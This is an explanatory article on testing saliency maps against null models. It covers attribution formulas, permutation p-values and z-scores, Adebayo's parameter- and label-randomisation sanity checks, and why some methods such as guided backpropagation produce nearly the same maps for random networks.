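# Testing saliency maps against null models: random networks, shuffled images and z-scores

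## What is a saliency map, and what is a null model?

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an array of scores for how much each pixel or region of an image matters to a model's output. Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap on top of the image. An attribution method is the procedure that computes the map from a model and an input. People want these maps because a classifier can reach the right answer for a bad reason. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which is the kind of fault a good map should expose.

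An attribution method will return a map for any network, even one with random weights, and the map can look convincing. A null model is a version of the model, the data or the input in which the experimenter has destroyed the relation being tested but kept as much else as possible. Its maps show what the method produces when that relation is absent. A real map is evidence for the relation only to the extent that it differs from these null maps.

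### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier takes an image x as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and computes a score for each possible class. It predicts the class with the highest score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network trained to recognise 1,000 classes from 1.2 million labelled photographs.

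Layers of simple units turn the image into the scores. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. In most image networks, a ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces any negative result with zero. The layers of a convolutional network slide small filters across the image, so their outputs, called feature maps, still have a height and a width. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the scores fit the labels.

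A saliency map concerns one image and one class. Reading a bright patch as important means claiming that the classifier's score for that class on that image depends on those pixels. Faithfulness is the degree to which that claim is true, regardless of whether the patch covers the animal. For the wolf classifier above, a faithful map highlights the snow.

### Eight attribution methods

Below, S is the score of the class in question and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. The gradient map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed, is

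∂S/∂xᵢ

or how fast the score changes when pixel i changes by a tiny amount. Their reasoning started from a linear classifier, whose weights one can read directly as importances. The gradient supplies the weights of the linear function that best matches a deep network close to the image.

Gradient times input is

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

which Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret as a first-order estimate of what the score would lose if one set the pixel to zero.

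The gradient and gradient times input can rank pixels differently even in a model small enough to check by hand. Let the score be S = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks the first pixel higher, while gradient times input is (0.3, 0.9), which ranks the second higher. Neither ranking is wrong, because a small change to the first pixel changes the score more than an equal change to the second, but the second pixel contributed more to the score.

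Both run into trouble where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a network with a single input. As x goes from 0 to 2 the score rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and gradient times input is zero as well. Their remedy is integrated gradients:

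(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients averages each pixel's gradient along a straight line from a baseline image x′, usually all black, to the real image x, then multiplies the average by the change in the pixel's value. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which accounts for the whole rise in the output. With many pixels, the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

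Another family of methods changes the rule by which a signal travels back from the score to the pixels. To compute an ordinary gradient, the signal r passes back through a ReLU only if that unit's input a was positive on the way forward. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, adds a second condition:

r′ = r if a > 0 and r > 0, otherwise 0

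so it also discards every negative signal on the way back. The result is sharp, but it is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves note.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) shares out the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score as the "relevance" of the output and pass it down layer by layer:

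Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is unit i's output times its weight into unit j

Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for the shares assigned to the biases and to a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, with the biases in the denominator and without that constant, LRP produces exactly the same map as gradient times input.

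Grad-CAM goes back only as far as the last convolutional layer, where Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the feature maps Aᵏ:

ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where αₖ is the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all positions

The map is a weighted sum of the feature maps, each with the average gradient of the score as its weight, and only the positive part survives. It is coarse, 14 × 14 in the networks VGG and AlexNet. Guided Grad-CAM restores the detail through a pixel-by-pixel product:

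(Grad-CAM, enlarged to the size of the image) × (guided backpropagation)

SmoothGrad is an add-on to any of these. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average the maps M of n copies of the image, each with fresh random noise g:

(1/n) · Σⱼ M(x + gⱼ), with gⱼ drawn from a normal distribution

They recommend noise of about 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

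Each formula defines "importance" slightly differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that every attribution method makes assumptions. They ask researchers to report those assumptions along with the heatmap.

### Why a plausible picture is weak evidence

An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that marks where brightness changes sharply. It uses no classifier and no training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared its output for three photographs with saliency maps from Inception v3, a widely used classifier, and found them strikingly similar. The edges fell on features that seem relevant to the class, as expected, since many of the sharp edges in a photograph of a bird belong to the bird. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the closest matches. The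 paper also blacked out everything in an image except its edges and computed the maps again. Those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as before.

This shows that a viewer cannot tell from the picture alone whether a map is faithful. Someone who sees a bright outline of a bird next to the label "bird" will tend to take the outline as the reason for the label, even if an edge detector produced it. Any of the maps may still be faithful, because a classifier may well rely on edges.

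Any method that multiplies by the input can also produce a good-looking picture because of the multiplication itself. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can create an edge in the product even where the gradient map has none. Multiplying can also hide features that matter to the classifier. If black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background is always 0 in the product, however much the classifier depends on it.

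The correct saliency map for a real network is usually unknown, so we usually can't check a map by comparing it with the correct one. In an example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, the network VGG-16 labels a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. The gradient map and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. We can't tell from the three maps whether Grad-CAM failed or the network did respond to the book.

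Smilkov and colleagues, who say there is no ground truth, judged maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object instead of the background. The wolf classifier's faithful map would fail that test. Another approach is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the class score drops, but the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical evaluation that would distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from damage to the data.

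An image has tens of thousands of pixels, but the network gives only one score for the class. Wang and colleagues observe that infinitely many maps are therefore consistent with a single prediction. The map we get depends on the method we choose. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

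### The permutation test

With a null model, researchers can test a saliency map without knowing the correct map. They only need to know what maps look like when the relation of interest is absent. The idea comes from the permutation test in statistics, which *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) traces back to Ronald Fisher in 1935.

Suppose a gardener picks three of six seedlings at random and feeds them fertiliser. The fed seedlings grow to 5, 8 and 9 cm and the others to 4, 6 and 7 cm, so the fed group is 1.67 cm taller on average. If fertiliser does nothing, each seedling would have grown to the same height whether or not it was fed. The gardener can therefore assign the label "fed" to three seedlings in all 20 possible ways and calculate the difference in average height each time. Those 20 differences form the null distribution. Four of them, including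 the real one, are at least 1.67 cm, so the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if fertiliser does nothing, is 4/20 = 0.2.

The reshuffling destroys the link between fertiliser and height. It keeps the six heights and the split into two groups of three, so neither can explain why the real difference stands out.

With more data there are too many arrangements to list, and one draws B of them at random. Write T for the observed statistic. Two numbers then place T against the null distribution:

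z = (T − null mean) / null standard deviation

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

where b of the B null draws are at least as extreme as T. For the seedlings the null mean is 0 and the standard deviation 1.53, so z = 1.09. Of the 19 other assignments, 3 reach the observed difference, and (3 + 1)/(19 + 1) is again 0.2. "Extreme" needs a direction, which the experimenter should fix beforehand.

The ones added to b and B count the observed value as one of the draws. If the null hypothesis is true, T is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, and the formula follows from that. The alternative, b/B, can be zero, and Phipson and Smyth show the problem this causes. If 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove those 30. *Exact testing with random permutations*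 (2014) sets out when the formula is exact, chiefly when no draw repeats another draw or the original arrangement. If repeats can occur, the result is slightly conservative.

The p-value therefore cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), which is 0.01 with 99 draws. The z-score has no such limit, so it is useful for comparing strong effects, but converting it to a probability requires knowing the shape of the null distribution. A normal curve has about 14% of its area above a z-score of 1.09, but the true figure for the seedlings is 20%.

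### Four nulls for a saliency map

A 2009 neuroscience study showed what can happen without such checks. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights random. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could still predict, to some extent, whether the sentiment was positive. The random network had learned nothing, so this success came from its architecture and the words in the sentences. Results from a trained BERT should therefore be compared with those from a random network, not just with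 chance.

So the choice of null model determines what a test can show. Four null models are used for saliency maps. Two of them involve cells, the squares of a regular grid over the image or the map.

| Null model | What it destroys | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Everything the network learned | Architecture and image | Does the map depend on what was learned? |
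| Permuted labels | The link between training images and their labels | Architecture, training images and training procedure | Does the map depend on the learned link between input and label? |
| Shuffled image cells | The arrangement of the image's content | The trained network and the pixels inside each cell | Does the map depend on how the content is arranged? |
| Shuffled map cells | The position of each score | The scores themselves | Is the map more clustered than its own values in random order? |

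The first two nulls come from Adebayo and colleagues, who compared maps from the real and the randomised network directly, without z-scores. A random network's filters still respond to the image, and its layers preserve the image's layout, so much of a map can come from the architecture alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions two alternatives to randomising the whole network, re-initialising a single block and using a partly trained network, each of which tests a different question.

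Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on permuted labels until they fitted more than 95% of them. The networks could do this only by memorising individual images, and they did no better than guessing on new ones. Maps from such networks provide a narrower test than maps from random networks. If an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

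Shuffling tests keep the trained network unchanged and permute the cells of either the input image or the saliency map. An image shuffle runs the model again on the permuted image to get a new saliency map. A map shuffle permutes the finished map without running the model, which takes very little compute but limits what it can test. Some measures of a map's focus, such as its entropy or the share of the total held by its top cells, ignore position, so a map shuffle doesn't change them. The null standard deviation is then zero, and the z-score is undefined. Measures of clustering do change, but often for an uninformative reason. For example, enlarging a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map to the size of a photograph makes neighbouring pixels alike by interpolation. On a grid finer than 14 × 14, the enlarged map will therefore score as more clustered than its shuffled versions whether or not the network has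 learned anything.

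## How do Adebayo's randomisation tests work, and which methods failed them?

Adebayo and colleagues used two of these nulls, random weights and permuted labels, to test attribution methods. In each test, they changed something that a useful map should depend on and checked whether the map changed too.

### The argument from invariance

An attribution method is invariant to a change in the model or the data if the change doesn't alter its maps. Every method is invariant to some changes, and this can be harmless. For example, adding 5 to a class score for every image doesn't alter the gradient map, which is fine because the extra 5 doesn't depend on any pixel.

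Other invariances make a method unsuitable for a particular task. Suppose an engineer suspects that a software bug has overwritten part of a network's weights with random numbers, and looks at saliency maps to find out. If the method produces the same maps for the intact and damaged networks, the engineer can't use them to tell which network they have, even if the maps are sharp and outline the right animal. The same reasoning applies to labels, as in the earlier example of CT scans with random diagnoses.

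By contrast, the gradient map of a linear model consists of the weights themselves, so any change to them appears directly in the map.

Passing is only a necessary condition. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative for the task at hand. For example, a procedure that ignores the network and fills every map with fresh random numbers passes, because its maps for a trained and a random network have nothing in common. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that this kind of noise easily scores highly.

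A failed test also counts against only some uses of a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map that ignores the weights may still reflect the network's architecture, and could be used for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. It is unsuitable for debugging a trained network, which also requires information about the weights.

### Randomising the weights

The parameter randomisation test comes in two versions. The cascading version works from the top of the network, the end that outputs the class scores, down to the image:

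1. Compute the trained network's map for an image.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and leave everything below it trained.
3. Compute the map for the same image again and measure its similarity to the original map.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, measure again, and continue until no trained weights remain.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on Inception v3 with images from ImageNet, the photograph collection on which the network had learned its 1,000 classes. The pre-trained network ranked the right class among its top five for 93.9% of test images. It has too many layers to randomise one at a time, so they randomised it in 17 blocks, starting with the layer that computes the class scores. The next 11 steps went down through the "mixed" blocks, which apply filters of several sizes side by side, and the last five covered the plain convolutional layers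 nearest the image. Each step replaced the weights, the biases and the batch-norm variables, which rescale the signal between layers. The new values came from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off. Uniformly distributed values gave the same results.

After the first step, the network's predictions are already worthless because a random top layer scores classes arbitrarily, but the other 16 blocks still contain everything they learned. A map that hardly changes at this point depends mostly on what those blocks detect and very little on how the network turns it into a decision.

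The cascade randomises each lower block only after everything above it, so one can't tell how much that block matters by itself. The second version, independent randomisation, therefore randomises one layer or block at a time and keeps the others trained.

Researchers have since added variants. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists several that randomise the whole network at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from either end. It also mentions averaging the results over noisy copies of the input to make them more stable.

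### Permuting the labels

The label randomisation test needs a new training run, which takes a lot of compute for a network the size of Inception v3. Adebayo and colleagues ran it on small networks and two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format). They also ran the parameter test on these networks.

One of the two was a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers (32 and 64 filters of 5 × 5 pixels), then a layer of 1,024 units and an output layer with one unit for each of the 10 classes. Trained on the true labels, it classified 99.2% of MNIST test images correctly. The other was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit takes input from all the units in the layer below. Its layers had 2,500, 1,500 and 10 units, and it reached 98.7% on MNIST. The MLP has no sliding filters, so any structure that survives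 in its maps can't come from convolution.

For each combination of network and dataset, Adebayo et al. trained a new network on fully permuted labels until its accuracy exceeded 95%. They then computed saliency maps for the same test images from this network and from the one trained on true labels, and compared each pair.

Because training has shaped the permuted-label network's weights, its maps can differ from those of an untrained network even though neither can classify new images.

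### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues rescaled the maps to the range from −1 to 1, then compared them using four measures of similarity. They acknowledge that rescaling can hide a method's special properties, such as the completeness of integrated gradients.

Two of the measures are Spearman correlations. To compute one, rank the pixels of each map by score and compare the ranks. Without ties, the formula is

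ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pixels and dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's ranks in the two maps. The result is 1 if both maps rank the pixels identically, −1 if the rankings are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The absolute version drops the minus signs before ranking, so it compares how strongly each pixel matters. The signed version also takes into account whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

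The absolute and signed correlations can differ greatly. Suppose a map of four pixels has scores (4, −3, 2, −1), and randomising the network keeps the size of each score but flips some of the signs. The absolute correlation is then always 1, but the signed correlation depends on which signs flip. Flipping the first two gives (−4, 3, 2, −1) and a signed correlation of −0.8, while flipping the second and third gives (4, 3, −2, −1) and 0.2. The signed correlation averages exactly 0 over all 16 possible sign patterns.

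The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches at the same position in the two maps. In the form that Binder and colleagues give, the value for a patch is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average scores in the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The first factor is high if the patches have similar averages, and the second is high if their scores rise and fall together. Adebayo and colleagues used patches of 5 × 5 pixels. A patch that has the same constant score in both maps gets the maximum value of 1, because the variances and covariance are all zero and the second factor reduces to C₂/C₂.

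The fourth measure is the correlation between the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). For each square of 16 × 16 pixels in a map, a histogram records how much of the change in brightness runs in each direction. The correlation is high when the two maps have edges running the same way in the same places. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and the HOG correlation only on ImageNet, because both measures suit natural photographs better than digits on a blank background.

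In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) computed gradient maps for pictures of clothing with two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on digits. The average SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.7, but the rank correlation was 0.0013. One measure would not have been enough to compare the maps, because they were much alike by SSIM but had almost no ranking in common.

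Cosine similarity, another common choice, has a similar weakness. It multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, adds up the products and divides by the product of the maps' magnitudes. The maps (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) have opposite rankings but a cosine of 0.98, because all the scores are positive and close together. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper about a small classifier for medical images, the classifier's built-in maps still had a cosine of 0.963 with the originals after full randomisation, but the rank correlation had turned negative. The overlap between the highest-scoring tenths of the two maps was 0.109, against 0.10 expected by chance.

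### Which methods passed and which failed

The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed the parameter test because Adebayo and colleagues found both sensitive to the weights. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps did not change on any of the networks or datasets, however much of the network the cascade had randomised. Randomising any layer independently also left the maps almost unchanged.

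Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell between passing and failing. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation reflected this visual similarity, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On Inception v3, the signed curves for both methods coincided with the curve for the plain gradient, which passed, so by this measure they are just as sensitive to the weights. Whether they pass therefore depends on whether the sign matters to the person reading the map, which became one of the main disputes about the test.

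Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the similarity measure. In the SSIM results for Inception v3, its curve is among the highest, next to those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. This high similarity may be due more to SSIM than to Grad-CAM. An enlarged Grad-CAM map is smooth, and its ReLU sets every negative region to zero, so small patches are often flat or nearly flat in the maps from both before and after randomisation. SSIM gives flat patches at the same level a score close to 1.

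The label test separated the methods less sharply. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation, which had not responded to random weights, changed visibly, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit in an image of a zero. Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign and kept the shape of the input, most clearly on MNIST, where the background is zero. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even though the network has learned only random labels.

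In a medical example in the paper's appendix, Adebayo and colleagues trained an Inception v4 network to predict a child's age in months from a radiograph of the bones. The task came from a Radiological Society of North America contest, which provided several thousand radiographs for training. They computed a guided backpropagation map for one radiograph, randomised the entire network, and computed the map again. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who used the first to see which bones had influenced the estimate would have got the same guidance from an untrained network.

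Some of the same researchers had judged the gradient less favourably in an earlier paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They used 200 ImageNet photographs from 10 classes and measured only rank correlation. For the gradient and integrated gradients, the correlation fell at first, then stayed steady while they randomised the middle blocks. They concluded that random networks produce maps similar to those of trained ones. The later paper, which replaced this one, added further measures and the label test, and reported that the gradient was sensitive.

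The 2018 results are mostly curves and pictures, but a recent rerun supplies numbers. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applied the cascade to 565 ImageNet photographs and reports the average similarity between the original map and the map after the last step. For VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two widely used convolutional networks, some of the results were:

| Method | VGG-16, absolute Spearman | VGG-16, HOG | ResNet-50, absolute Spearman | ResNet-50, HOG |
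|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.233 | 0.214 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.277 | 0.424 |
| LRP (with a stabilising constant) | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.250 | 0.393 |

The methods fall in the same order as in the 2018 findings, with the gradient and Grad-CAM keeping little of the original map and integrated gradients keeping more. But the gradient's result is much less clear on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. This may be partly because the rerun left ResNet-50's normalisation layers at their trained values, whereas Adebayo and colleagues randomised those layers in Inception v3.

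In their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascade on another network, VGG-16, and again guided backpropagation failed, as its maps were invariant to the weights of the higher layers. Several other methods that change the rule for passing signals back, including some variants of LRP, failed in the same way. So did a newer method, SplitLRP, in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026). After the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 were randomised, its maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG correlation of about 0.99 with the originals. However, guided backpropagation passed a modified test with purpose-built tasks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), so its failure depends at least partly on the network's task.

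The 2020 paper also tested whether people can use saliency maps for debugging. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the classifier's predictions and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated whether the classifier was fit for sale. When the top layer was random, they firmly rejected the classifier, but because its labels were wrong and rarely because of the maps. Yet the gradient had passed the parameter test, so its maps do contain information about the randomisation.

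### Random noise as a reference

A similarity of 0.3 or 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated maps would score. The appendix to the 2018 paper supplies one reference point. Adebayo and colleagues took gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photographs and compared them with masks of Gaussian noise, in which every pixel's score is an independent draw from a bell curve. They did the same for integrated gradients and gradient times input, and also compared random masks with each other. The averages were:

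| Comparison | Signed Spearman | Absolute Spearman | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map and Gaussian noise | −0.00049 | 0.00032 | −0.0016 | 0.00027 |
| Integrated gradients map and Gaussian noise | 0.00084 | 0.00059 | 0.0048 | 0.00018 |
| Gradient times input map and Gaussian noise | 0.00081 | 0.00099 | −0.0024 | 0.00023 |
| Two masks of uniform noise | 0.00016 | −0.0015 | 0.078 | 0.00076 |
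| Two masks of Gaussian noise | 0.00018 | 0.00043 | −0.0013 | 0.00023 |

Nearly all of these values are within 0.005 of zero, except the HOG correlation of 0.078 between two masks of uniform noise. The table confirms that the measures don't give every pair a high value, so the high similarity of the guided backpropagation maps is real.

Comparing maps with independent noise reveals little about smaller similarities, because such noise is a weak reference. The problem is familiar from brain imaging, where researchers correlate maps of activity with maps of gene expression or anatomy. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* (Koussis, Pang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the case of two maps of pure noise with N points each, whose correlation averages zero and has a variance of 1/N. An image for Inception v3 has 299 × 299 pixels, so N is 89,401 and the standard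 deviation is 1/299, or about 0.003. Averaging over 50 images reduces it to about 0.0005. The rank correlations in the table are about as close to zero as this arithmetic predicts. Any picture would have given similar values, because the noise is independent of the picture it is compared with.

Neighbouring pixels in a saliency map tend to have similar scores, so the map contains far fewer independent values than pixels, and two unrelated maps can correlate by chance much more easily than two images of pure noise. A 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map has only 196 values, however much it is enlarged. Even if all 196 were independent, the standard deviation of a chance correlation would be 1/14, or about 0.07, which is more than 20 times the figure for noise at full resolution. A correlation of 0.1 between two such maps would therefore be unremarkable, even though it looks very large next to the values in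 the table.

The choice of null maps can change whether a correlation is significant. Koussis and colleagues compared a map of gene expression across the brain with a map summarising where different mental functions are located. They tested the correlation against two sets of artificial maps, both designed to be as smooth as the real one. The z-score was 2.55 (p = 0.008) against the first set and 1.14 (p = 0.39) against the second, which came from their own method. They suspect the first set gave the stronger result because its maps were noisier than they should have been, which made the null distribution too narrow.

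The two saliency maps in a randomisation test also come from the same photograph and the same architecture, a shared origin that brain maps of different quantities need not have. A closer reference would be the similarity between the maps of two independently randomised networks for the same image. If the trained network's map is no further from a random network's map than two random networks' maps are from each other, the measure has detected no effect of training.

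*Playing the Network Backward* uses such a reference for its own measure, a distance from 0 to 1 between the backward calculations of two networks. When the distance was averaged over 500 pairs of randomised networks for each of three architectures, most of the averages were between 0.94 and 0.97, slightly below the 1 that one might expect for unrelated networks. A trained network at a distance of 0.95 from a random one may therefore already be as far from it as an unrelated network would be.

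Adebayo and colleagues present their method as a relative of the statistical randomisation test, but they set no cut-off for how much a map must change and no error rate, so we can't say how often the procedure would fail a sensitive method or pass an insensitive one. The curves in the earlier paper have bands of one standard deviation, but these show how much the correlation varied from image to image, not how much it would vary with a new draw of random weights.

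This hardly matters for guided backpropagation, because a map that stays practically the same after every trained weight is randomised needs no significance test. It matters a good deal for integrated gradients, whose absolute rank correlation of 0.207 on VGG-16 is far above the level for independent noise. Part of that correlation may be common to any two maps of the same photograph, and we can't work out how much from the comparison with noise.

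## Why do some methods draw much the same map for a random network?

A map can keep its shape after randomisation because the attribution method copies the image into the map, or because the network's architecture responds to the image in the same places whatever its weights are. A linear model helps to separate these two causes because it has no layers or ReLUs, so any shape its maps keep after randomisation comes from the method.

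### A linear model

Let the score be S(x) = w · x, the sum of each pixel times its weight. The gradient map is then w, so random weights give a map of white noise.

For integrated gradients, the gradient is w at every point of the path from the baseline x′ to the image x, so the score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ wᵢ dα = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

With a black baseline coded as 0, this is the same as gradient times input. If the weights are random, the map is a noisy copy of the image.

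Adebayo and colleagues give half this value, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/2, in their 2018 paper. The half is a slip, because it violates completeness. In the earlier example S = 3x₁ + x₂, with x = (0.1, 0.9) and a black baseline, the scores are 0.3 and 0.9, which add up to S(x) − S(x′) = 1.2. The halved scores add up to only 0.6. The extra factor appears if one differentiates S(x′ + α(x − x′)) with respect to x, because the chain rule multiplies w by α, which averages ½ over the path. The standard definition uses the gradient of S at the intermediate point, which is w. The slip doesn't affect the paper's conclusion, because rescaling a map removes any constant factor.

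Sundararajan and Taly used completeness in *A Note about* (2018), their response to the first of the two Adebayo papers. They randomised a digit classifier layer by layer and printed the sum of the raw scores under each integrated gradients map. That sum can change a lot while the rescaled picture stays the same.

### Multiplying by the image

Suppose an image x has 10,000 pixels, of which 8,000 are 0 and the rest are 1, much like a digit on a blank background. Multiplying x pixel by pixel by two random gradients, u and v, gives two noisy copies of the image, x · u and x · v. Both are 0 on the same 8,000 pixels, whatever the gradients are.

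Without the signs, those 8,000 pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, and the 2,000 lit pixels fill the top ranks in both. Only the order within the top 2,000 is random. If a fraction q of the pixels is lit, and tied pixels get their average rank, the expected absolute Spearman correlation is approximately

ρ = 3(1 − q) / (3(1 − q) + q²)

which is 0.98 for q = 0.2. With the signs, each lit pixel is equally likely to land above or below zero in each map, so the expected correlation is 0. Integrated gradients showed the same split between the two measures on Inception v3.

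The effect is weaker for photographs, which rarely have so many zeros. The same calculation gives an absolute correlation of about 0.4 for an image whose pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Integrated gradients scored 0.207 in the recent rerun of the cascade on VGG-16, so multiplication by the image could account for the whole score. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs by random gradients and found that the image dominates the product.

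Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect in an Inception network by computing integrated gradients with and without the factor (x − x′). They ran the cascade with 10 random draws per layer. From the third step on, the maps without the factor looked random, while the maps with it still showed the image and had an SSIM almost twice as high. The signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was random, as the calculation above predicts.

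Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested BERT on the sentiment of film reviews, but the effect did not appear in text, where both versions changed after randomisation. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and they added up the scores of these numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores probably cancelled in the sum, and the lists have no visible outline to preserve.

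They recommend that users compare maps with and without the factor. Without it, the map's values no longer add up to S(x) − S(x′), and the map shows how sensitive S is to each pixel along the path rather than how much each pixel contributed.

### One convolutional layer

Architecture can also leave a picture in the map, even for the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The argument is easier to follow for a single row of pixels and a filter with three weights. Unit i computes

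zᵢ = w₁xᵢ₋₁ + w₂xᵢ + w₃xᵢ₊₁

and the score is S = Σᵢ ReLU(zᵢ). Write aᵢ = 1 if zᵢ is positive (the unit is on) and aᵢ = 0 if not. Pixel j feeds three units: unit j + 1 with weight w₁, unit j with weight w₂ and unit j − 1 with weight w₃. Only the units that are on pass anything back, so

∂S/∂xⱼ = w₁aⱼ₊₁ + w₂aⱼ + w₃aⱼ₋₁

The brightness of the pixels matters only through the on/off pattern. In a flat region, neighbouring units are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. It can change only where the pattern changes, which tends to be at an edge. Here is a row that jumps from brightness 1 to brightness 5, with two very different filters (the row continues unchanged on both sides):

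| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter (2, 1, −2): unit on? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter (2, 1, −2): gradient | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Filter (1, −3, 1): unit on? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter (1, −3, 1): gradient | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both maps mark the edge, although neither filter has learned anything. Raising the brightness on the right from 5 to 50 wouldn't change either gradient, because the same units would stay on.

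Some filters miss edges. The filter (1, 1, 1) keeps all its units on, so its gradient is 3 everywhere, and (2, 1, −2) misses an edge that runs from bright to dark. But a typical layer has dozens of filters, and together they will mark most edges. In their first paper, Adebayo and colleagues conjectured that low-level features such as edges dominate the maps, and that the architecture largely determines them.

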